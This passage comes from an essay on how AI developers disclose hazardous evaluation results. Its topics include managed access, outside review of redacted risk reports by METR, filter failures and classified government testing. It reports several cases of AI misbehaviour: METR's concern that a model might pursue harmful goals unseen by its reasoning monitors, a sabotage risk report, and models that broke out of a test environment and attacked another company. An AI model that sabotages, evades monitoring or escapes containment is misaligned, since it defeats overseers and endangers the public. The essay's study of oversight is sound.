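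The channel proved hard to build. Somebody had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and on what evidence, while health laboratories wanted the information for their work on the virus. Export controls added a legal problem, since they generally exempt published research but can cover the same material when someone shares it privately. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that redacting the papers was unworkable in this case, because nobody could quickly set up and regulate such a channel under so many national and international laws. They preferred full publication after a delay.

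The board met again in March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* printed the first in May and *Science* the second in June. The board reversed its position partly because of the revisions and new information, and partly because of the missing channel. Without a channel, the details could only be published to everyone or withheld from everyone, a choice that graded disclosure is supposed to avoid.

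### The IBBIS arrangement

In October 2025, *Science* published another sensitive paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), which reported gaps in the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. This time, the most sensitive data and code were placed under managed access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, no leading scientific journal is known to have formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

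The team had been deciding whom to trust since 2023. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes one of the team's working rules, that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. This is a sensible way to choose members of a trusted network because it is based on how much the information would add to what a person can already do. The team also waited to disclose the problem publicly until screening companies had widely adopted fixes.

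The team then had to decide what to publish. The experts it consulted gave contradictory advice, and the journal's peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the paper, explained on a Microsoft podcast that the team asked of each item whether publishing it would make an attack easier than it already was with public tools. The team restricted three sets of material, in rising order of concern: the test sequences, the same sequences with the screening results, and the complete code.

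Researchers may apply to IBBIS for access by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. Alexanian described access as the normal outcome and said the rules exist mainly to exclude the few people who should not have the material.

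Microsoft funds the arrangement through an endowment to IBBIS meant to last in perpetuity. The terms allow material to be released once the danger subsides, and to be passed to another trusted organisation if IBBIS cannot continue. The endowment means IBBIS does not have to charge applicants or raise money every year. But Microsoft employs two of the paper's authors, and IBBIS employs another. A scientist who wants to use the restricted data to challenge the paper's results must therefore apply to an organisation with some stake in them. The promise to give reasons for a refusal makes unfair treatment easier to detect.

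The process seems to have made more information public. Alexanian said the final paper restored a lot of information missing from the preliminary version of December 2024, partly because its authors compared each item with what was already available. She also said readers found the work more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity, many of which contained little data.

The main drawback was how long it took. Bruce Wittmann, the paper's lead author, recalled in the Microsoft podcast that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. Deciding what to publish and how took another year and a half to nearly two years. AI developers who issue several model reports a year could not repeat that process for each one, although they could reuse the rules. The project also had two advantages that the H5N1 research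 lacked. Companies could fix the screening software before publication, and nobody needed the data to respond to an urgent public health threat. Microsoft's accounts date from the launch, before anyone could know how many applicants would be approved or whether anything would leak.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, would apply the same principle to software by tying access to the risk each tool poses. It treats managed access as a foundation for overseeing how people use the tools. The owner of a tool that runs on a server can watch what users do and cut off their access. This kind of oversight is harder with documents, because readers can remember what they read even after losing access.

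### What outside evaluators would see

Outside evaluators perhaps have the best claim to unpublished material, because they need it to test a model properly. Charnock and colleagues divide the non-public information a developer could give them into four types and propose three levels for each. In their scheme, "dual-use" material has both harmless and harmful applications.

| Type of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
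|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources, included dual-use topics, and the fields covered in later training | The share of dual-use data and an estimate of how much got past the filters | The full composition of the data, how the company selected it, and supervised searches |
| Deployment | The model's standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations and the settings for running the model | The design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
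| Internal tests | Statements about the company's own test runs, including any conflicting results | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards, types of incident and known weaknesses | The design, thresholds and measured performance of the filters | Direct access to the filters, the data behind the model's refusals, and rules for employees |

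At the minimal level, a developer may answer only yes or no. OpenAI, for example, assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such an answer reveals almost nothing hazardous and can alert an evaluator to a problem, but the evaluator has to take it on trust.

The substantial level treats sample sizes and confidence intervals as non-public, although STREAM asks developers to publish them. This shows a weakness in graded disclosure, because a developer can put harmless but embarrassing figures in the confidential tier and truthfully say that it has disclosed them. Developers should therefore have to justify what they put in that tier as well as what they redact.

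Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining information with access to the model and time to test it. The lowest might suit a minor update, the middle one a significant jump in ability, and the highest a release decision that depends on the evaluation. These levels do not follow the table exactly. Even at the lowest level, evaluators would see how well the safeguards perform, because the European Code of Practice expects them to assess this. At the middle level, they would learn no more about training data than at the lowest, since no leading company appears to have disclosed more. Charnock and colleagues consider the middle level clearly feasible for companies today.

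Lack of time may limit outside evaluators as much as secrecy does. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time could not make much use of full transcripts even if the company supplied them.

An evaluator with deeper access might leak material, misuse it, or unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to a rival. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file. Internal transcripts may also contain details about specific pathogens, so a developer could remove any that are not central to the result or limit the most sensitive reports to evaluators with strong security.

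After a dangerous result, the Forum would let a developer tell the public less, and Charnock and colleagues would have the developer show evaluators more. Together, the two proposals make the best case for graded disclosure, because the evidence about the most dangerous models would go to people who can examine it. But the public would benefit only if those people could report what they found. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the main legal safeguards, and an agreement broad enough to protect the material could also prevent an evaluator from saying that the developer's conclusion is wrong.

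## The case for a redacted public report checked by an outside reviewer

Supporters of redacted reports want the developer to publish one report with the hazardous or confidential passages cut and every cut marked, and to give the full text to an independent reviewer. The reviewer would then publicly state what kind of information is missing, whether the developer's reasons for withholding it are sound, and whether any cut is a material redaction, meaning that its content could change a reader's judgement of the report's conclusion.

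A reviewer can usually describe what a redacted passage shows without revealing anything dangerous in it. Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation cuts a paragraph on how its testers tried to get the model's best performance. The paragraph might describe a dangerous technique, or it might show that the testers stopped trying after an afternoon. A reviewer who has read it can say which in one sentence that is of no use to an attacker. If the paragraph includes a sixth run that scored above the level of concern, the reviewer can report that too, without the method. The reviewer's opinion covers the whole report and all the cuts, whereas an attestation under STREAM covers individual withheld items.

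Expecting a review should also change what developers cut. Without a reviewer, a company takes little risk in labeling an embarrassing passage a threat to public safety, because nobody outside will read it. The risk is greater if a reviewer will publish an opinion on the label.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic has written this procedure into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which lists four grounds for cutting material from a risk report: legal compliance (including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other organisations), intellectual property (including the technical details of training), public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic says it may also cut material on other grounds. It promises to keep cuts to a minimum and disclose each one, but warns that the reasons it gives will often be very general. For example, the table of contents of its February 2026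 Risk Report lists an item between the appendices on protection levels and model security only as "Appendix redacted", so readers know that the appendix exists but not what it is about.

Reviewers see far more than the public does. Under the policy, Anthropic may withhold a passage from them only to obey a legal prohibition or preserve its own legal rights, not merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. It may divide the report among several specialists as long as at least one sees each section. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

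The reviewers assess the substance of the report as well as the redactions. They say whether it contains enough information, how good the reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They must keep confidential information secret, including a model's architecture, cost and size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

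### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company has committed to a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. A report counts as significantly redacted if the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

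The company judges whether both conditions hold. As the policy is written, a report counts as significantly redacted if any one of four parties finds that it is: the chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps oversee the company), or the responsible scaling officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy). Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object if they thought the public version hid too much. The Trust can request a review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold, but that review may be private.

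These checks are useful, but the definition of "highly capable" leaves a large gap. It covers only AI research, so a model's ability to help with weapons does not count. According to MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, the company already treats several models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could cut most of the biological chapter from a report on such a model, and the policy would not require it to show the missing pages to anyone outside the company unless the Trust intervened.

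### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

Anthropic tried out the procedure before adopting these rules. In October 2025 it released a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for possible future obligations. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as hiding a flaw in computer code or corrupting safety research, that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report put this risk at very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) said it had cut text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive and would bring too little public benefit if published.

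METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a full account of what the evaluation group saw. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted versions of the report, an unredacted draft of an internal review, sample data from its earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR then sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, asked further questions in writing and in calls with staff, and asked whether any employee had acted as a whistleblower over the report or the documents it relied on.

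Anthropic asked METR to judge the cuts by the same four criteria that now appear in its policy.

| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material is missing, and how much? | Relatively little: technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, and the state of its internal research |
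| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons correct? | Yes, all the missing text concerns misuse or commercial secrets |
| Balance | Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, publishing the text would have done little for transparency or safety, or even some harm |
| Materiality | Do any of the cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Only certain details about how the models compare were material to METR's assessment |

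METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. Readers can therefore treat unmarked text as complete, rather than wonder whether a sentence is missing.

The material passages concerned how much stronger one model was than another. METR's view that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks depended partly on evidence that it was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Extending the report's conclusion to Opus 4.1 required similar evidence comparing it with Opus 4. Anthropic had estimated the growth in effective compute, a measure of how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. METR thought the company was right to withhold the estimate but recommended a public summary of the missing evidence. The final report therefore discloses that Anthropic gave METR such an estimate and includes some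 details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4.

Readers therefore know which part of the argument they have to take on trust, and that an outsider has seen the evidence for it. They still cannot check whether METR read the estimate correctly, but they take much less on trust than if they had to accept the whole report. A rival expert could also challenge the inference by asking how much growth in compute would have changed METR's conclusion.

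METR's answer was also more useful than the question required. Anthropic asks whether a cut is material to the reviewer's disagreements, but METR relied on these passages when it agreed with the company. If METR had answered the question literally, it could have said that no cut was material, and the public would not have learned that part of the reassurance rested on withheld evidence. Reviewers should report any cut on which their opinion depends, whether they agree or disagree with the company.

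METR thought the report might be overconfident about how well monitoring would catch misbehaviour, because Opus 4 might pursue a harmful goal without spelling it out in its written reasoning. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says the company dealt with many of its objections by changing the report, which is what a review should achieve. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the list shrank because the report was corrected or because the review was softened, but publishing both counts at least lets readers ask about the change.

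METR withheld something too. It printed its list of assumptions but was unable to publish Anthropic's replies.

### The 2026 reviews

When Anthropic prepared a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it gave the same two reasons for its cuts and said that some outside reviewers would see the missing text. One of them, METR, received a version with five passages that were cut from the public one, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. METR used this material again when it reviewed Anthropic's first regular risk report, dated February 2026. Reviewers who return to the same company can thus use what they already know, while a new reviewer would have to request it.

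The later review covers one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model pose very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of the review in May, explained the differences in an appendix, and promised a further update if changes to the public report materially affected its opinions. This is sensible because an attestation applies only to the text the reviewer read. If a company edits the report afterwards, even to answer the reviewer's criticisms, readers need to know which version the reviewer approved.

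The delay before an outside review appears also matters. METR's review came out about three months after the date of the report, and Anthropic now publishes a new report every three to six months, so the next report may be almost due by the time a reviewer has finished checking the redactions in the last one. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before its board and the Trust consider the report, which would make the findings more useful to the people deciding what to do about the risk.

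### The filter failure in the August 2026 Risk Report

A company can disclose a serious failure without describing anything hazardous, as Anthropic did in the risk report it published on August 14, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon in May 2025. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

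The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for instance in red-teaming, which involves deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

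To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the users had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmful or harmless uses, but no clear misuse.

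These figures are almost useless to an attacker because they identify no pathogen, no dangerous question and no way past a working filter. The description of the cause goes beyond numbers, but Anthropic has repaired the fault it describes. The figures are still detailed enough for a reviewer to find a weakness in the investigation. Staff read 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Even if none of those 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the other 348 could be, at 95% confidence. By Anthropic's own account, an attacker could have hidden in red-teaming work. Reading all 378 would have been a small task compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

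The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. A developer can estimate this by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model finds. The developer can then publish the percentage found without revealing the examples.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that short conversations are so safe, since an attacker might be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve. The public text contains enough information for both sides to argue about how attacks happen.

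The failure led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. The original rating had not considered the contractor platforms at all, and the company says the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist. Separately, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

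The same report describes another lapse on the contractor platforms, again mostly by saying how long things took. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the lapse from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Readers can see that the company responded quickly but was slow to notice the problem, even though the report doesn't disclose the flaw itself.

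Anthropic disclosed the failures under its own policy, not as a result of outside review. thezvi thinks Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to, but he considers the report good news only on the assumption that the company is not silently omitting the worst. An outside reviewer with the full text could test that assumption.

### What the AI-written review found missing

Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the redactions. It gave the model access to internal documents, staff messages and the company's code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it opens by acknowledging the conflict of interest and describes the section it covers as candid and largely faithful to the record.

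The review makes three criticisms, which Anthropic published. It describes one section as more reassuring than the full record supports. It points out that the report relies on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had failed repeatedly, and that some test material had leaked into the training data. It also objects that Anthropic completely removed an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended. The review argues that the company could have printed an abstracted version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

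The procedure is meant to produce findings like the objection to leaving out the incident. Readers learn from it that the cut is material and that a less drastic cut was possible, but they learn nothing about the incident itself. Mythos 5 also had access to the company's messages and code, whereas METR in 2025 worked from documents, written answers and interviews. An AI reviewer could therefore be a cheap way to find questionable cuts in a long report.

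The model cannot replace an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained it, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions, and the report under review was partly about whether such models can be trusted. Anthropic's agreement also doesn't settle how important the incident was, because readers still know nothing about it. Thezvi fears the incident might be worse than the failures the company disclosed.

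The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review but had not done so when the report appeared. Anthropic judged that the rule making such a review compulsory did not apply, because AI could not yet replace its research staff and its research, though much faster, had not doubled in speed. So the policy did not guarantee an independent opinion on the one redaction that Anthropic's own reviewer had singled out.

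### Chemical and biological sections

The best evidence for this approach comes from subjects other than weapons. METR notes that the 2025 sabotage report was not meant to cover help for novices making biological weapons, and METR's May 2026 review deals with automated research. METR read the sabotage report's redacted passages and ruled on each one, but it is unclear whether any outside reviewer has yet publicly done the same for a chemical or biological section. MCNAIR has criticised Anthropic's assessment of these risks for Claude Mythos 5.1, and urges the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments, but this criticism is not a review of the redactions.

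METR's favourable finding does not automatically extend to biological sections. In 2025, METR mainly had to weigh competitors' possible gains against the public's interest in details about training. Reviewing a biological section is harder because the reviewer must judge whether a passage would help someone cause mass deaths, and an expert in AI may not be able to do that. Anthropic's policy lets specialists review different sections, but somebody still has to decide whether the sections together support the company's overall rating.

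Legal restrictions could also keep the reviewer from seeing the whole report. The company may withhold a passage even from reviewers when the law forbids sharing it, and export controls and national security rules are much more likely to apply to weapons research than to a description of office software. If the company withholds any passages from the reviewer, the reviewer should say so publicly. Otherwise readers will assume that the attestation covers the whole report.

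The reviewer's verdict can also reveal sensitive information. Saying that a redacted passage about training was material does little harm. But if a biological section lists several routes to a weapon, saying that the redaction under one of them explains the high risk rating would create an attention hazard by pointing readers to that route. The reviewer can avoid this by giving one judgement for the whole section, though readers then won't learn which redaction mattered.

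### Reviewer independence

Outside review depends on the reviewer's willingness to reach conclusions the company dislikes. Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and know how such tests can mislead. Reviewers must have reasons to be candid, and the reviewing organisation, the people involved and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also must not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company.

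The rule on incentives is looser than it looks. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend *entirely* on continued work with AI companies, so a group that earns most of its income that way could still qualify. The minimum conflict-of-interest rules also do not mention people who hope to work for the company later, a common worry in a small field where evaluators and developers recruit from the same pool.

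METR and SecureBio also depend on developers for access to unreleased models and confidential files, and a group that embarrasses one company may find the next less willing to grant it. SecureBio has the biological expertise to review a weapons section, but it would face the same pressure not to embarrass developers. Funding from foundations or governments would not remove that pressure, because the company would still control the evidence.

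Reviewers may also become involved in the work they assess. Thezvi reports that a METR staff member tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its models and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. The test made the system better understood and probably safer. But if METR later has to assess whether the monitoring is adequate, it will partly be judging its own advice. Financial auditors face the same problem when their firm also does consulting, and the usual remedies are to separate the teams or disclose the overlap.

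Anthropic selects its own reviewers after consulting its board and getting the Trust's approval. That approval is a real constraint, but it would be stronger if the Trust drew up the list and the company could object only to actual conflicts of interest. Rotating reviewers would reduce their dependence on one client, but new reviewers would lack the accumulated knowledge that METR brought to its second and third reviews.

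METR has reason to guard its reputation, since its approval is useless, even to Anthropic, if nobody believes it. Its published disagreements are some evidence that this incentive works. But METR agreed with the main conclusion of the 2025 report and with all of its redactions, so that review does not show what happens when a reviewer disagrees. Under the policy, a reviewer who disagreed could say publicly that a redaction is unjustified. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer would still decide whether the risk assessment was adequate, and the company could still leave the passage out.

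## The case for publishing only the verdict

An outside review works only if someone can lawfully show the reviewer the withheld evidence. Governments restrict some weapons evidence so tightly that a developer cannot share it, and in the nuclear field the developer may never have seen it. Supporters of the most cautious approach would therefore publish only the conclusion and leave the evidence with the few people cleared to read it.

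### The Smyth Report

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of official secrecy of any technology, yet that record began with a surprisingly full disclosure. In 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write an account of it. The US government released his account, the Smyth Report, days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945.

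Smyth and Richard Tolman, an adviser to the project's director, General Leslie Groves, had written rules for what the report could contain. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a fact had to pass three tests. It had to be important for understanding the project or useful to American scientists. Competent scientists had to know it already, or be able to work it out once they knew that the project had succeeded. And it had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be discoverable within a year by 15 scientists, at most five of them senior, in a well-equipped college laboratory. The last test is an early measure of uplift, because it depends on how much work publication would save a competent rival. The rules excluded all information about the bomb's construction.

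Smyth recalled in his 1962 article *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that Tolman checked the final draft against the rules paragraph by paragraph. Officials who wanted secrecy also supported the report, because so many people had worked on the bomb that complete silence was impossible, and an official account would limit what anyone else could say. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy history, Groves used the foreword to enforce that limit, telling readers not to ask for more and threatening penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed more without permission.

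Smyth doubted that Americans could have debated civilian control of atomic energy with less information. He also thought that publication had done little harm, though he was judging his own work and admitted that nobody could measure what other countries had gained from it. Any large industrial country with good engineers could eventually build a bomb once it knew that one would work, and the world learned that from Hiroshima. That knowledge probably helped rival governments more than anything in the report. A verdict can therefore be sensitive even when the evidence is withheld.

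### Restricted data and nuclear tests of AI models

The debate that Smyth welcomed led to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made secrecy the default. The act defined restricted data to include "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", except whatever the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish without harming the common defence. Officials therefore had to act to release a fact, rather than to conceal it as under ordinary classification. Quist reports that one of the commission's early directors of classification found it hard to conclude that any release would do no harm. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the 1946 act and is still in force, kept secrecy as the default.

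The definition depends on a fact's subject, regardless of who discovered it. Courts have not settled whether it can bind private citizens who work from public sources. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

If an AI model correctly answers a question about weapon design, the developer's staff may be holding restricted data, but they usually lack the clearance to find out whether the answer is correct. Someone with clearance therefore has to write the questions and mark the answers.

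Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to assess nuclear risks from its models. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company said that it ran no nuclear-risk tests of its own and did not publish the agency's results. The agency gave it only high-level metrics and guidance.

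A developer in this position can tell the public that the tests took place, who ran them and what safeguards it added. It cannot hire an ordinary outside reviewer to check the agency's marking, and it cannot print a redacted sample question if it never received one. The agency could help readers by stating publicly that it had tested a particular model and whether it agreed with the developer's rating. This would serve as the kind of attestation that STREAM requires when a developer withholds evidence.

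### When a verdict is enough

The argument for verdicts extends beyond nuclear weapons. Redaction works on one document at a time, but an adversary can combine several. Two developers might cut different details from their reports on the same subject, so that reports that are safe separately become dangerous together. After the war, the committee of scientists led by Tolman that drew up the first declassification rules had the same concern. It recommended that no document reviewer receive the complete list of secret and releasable topics, because the full list gave too clear a picture of the project.

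Governments also know things about attackers that developers can only guess at. A developer may assume that most novices lack the necessary laboratory skill, while an intelligence agency may know that a particular group has the skill but lacks something else. Justifying a high risk rating in public could expose the agency's source and alert the group that it was being watched.

A developer can also publish a verdict before it has proof. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who thought the risk was very real but could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the company for acting without definitive evidence. If OpenAI had waited until it could publish a convincing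 demonstration, it would have released the model with weaker protection in the meantime. Similarly, a severity score for a software flaw helps companies decide how urgently to act without showing them how to exploit the flaw.

But the ChatGPT agent example concerns bad news, which is easier to believe because it is not self-serving. Readers need more evidence for a claim that a model is safe, but a policy of publishing only verdicts gives them the same amount for both kinds of claim.

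They also need to know how often the test is wrong. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models cross the danger threshold, and a test wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the test misses 30 of the dangerous models, then 30 of the 885 models it clears, or 3.4%, are dangerous. If it misses 80, then 80 of the 935 it clears, or 8.6%, are dangerous. A reader who sees only "threshold not crossed" cannot tell which test was used. Testers can rarely estimate a miss rate precisely, but publishing a rough one would barely help an attacker.

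### Current verdicts at OpenAI and Anthropic

A rating means little unless the developer has published its definition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. In cybersecurity, a High model removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, and a Critical one could, by itself, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. Both ratings require safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development.

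In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described the model as its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. This was again a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. It limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

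Outsiders had already argued that OpenAI was slow to use the top rating. In July, two of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026) reported that some experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development. They could make that case only because OpenAI had published its definitions and an account of the attack, which gave them something to compare its rating with.

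Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but acknowledged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A reader told only that the model had not crossed CB-2 would have missed this warning, which does not describe how to make a weapon.

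A verdict also doesn't show how well the resulting safeguards work. NTI asks how OpenAI would vet researchers for access to restricted abilities, and how quickly it could detect and stop someone misusing the system. The answers matter more to public safety than whether a model falls just above or just below the threshold. A developer could answer with approval rates and response times without describing a weapon.

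### The unpublished US testing framework

The US government may withhold even the verdict. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told several agencies to create a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

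The order also calls for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence, and it describes the benchmarking process, but not the framework, as classified.

The administration finished the framework by the start of August and discussed it with companies on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. The White House had no plans to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. The public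 knows that Astra went through the process because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. He called it "productive", which doesn't reveal what the testers found.

On September 9 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led 28 organisations in asking the president to publish the framework. The signatories accept that national security or confidentiality may justify withholding some portions, but they insist that the government publish the standards, requirements, structure and "operational details", meaning how the review runs rather than anything that would help an attacker. They argue that Congress needs the framework to write good laws, and that showing it only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News that the public has a right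 to know how the government interprets the law on these issues.

A published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and does not check, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). This is the best reply to the letter, though the administration had not publicly made it. An adversary who knew that testers never examined a certain kind of attack might look for a model that was good at that kind of attack. The article answers that the government could publish who conducts the review, and on what timetable, without revealing the tests.

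That answer is convincing for most of what the coalition wants. Tolman's committee made a similar division in 1946, when it announced its general recommendations in a press release while the detailed guide stayed classified. The current secrecy would also do little to stop developers from preparing their models for the tests, since the largest developers have already seen the framework. Secrecy is easier to justify for the exact threshold at which a model becomes "covered". A developer that knew the figure could tune a model to score just below it, and an attacker could look for models that had narrowly escaped review.

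Secret standards matter even though the framework is voluntary, because the government has other ways to act on its findings. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen their security. Customers who had built products on those models had no public standard for judging beforehand how likely this was. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objects that outsiders will not know the criteria, the companies covered or the reasons for any outcome. In an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators asked the administration for the public process and standards it uses to limit access to models. They proposed an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would protect secret evidence without hiding the rules.

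The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on September 1 to enforce a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group wants the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* adds that the group asked for an injunction covering records that are not classified, so it could win without exposing any classified tests.

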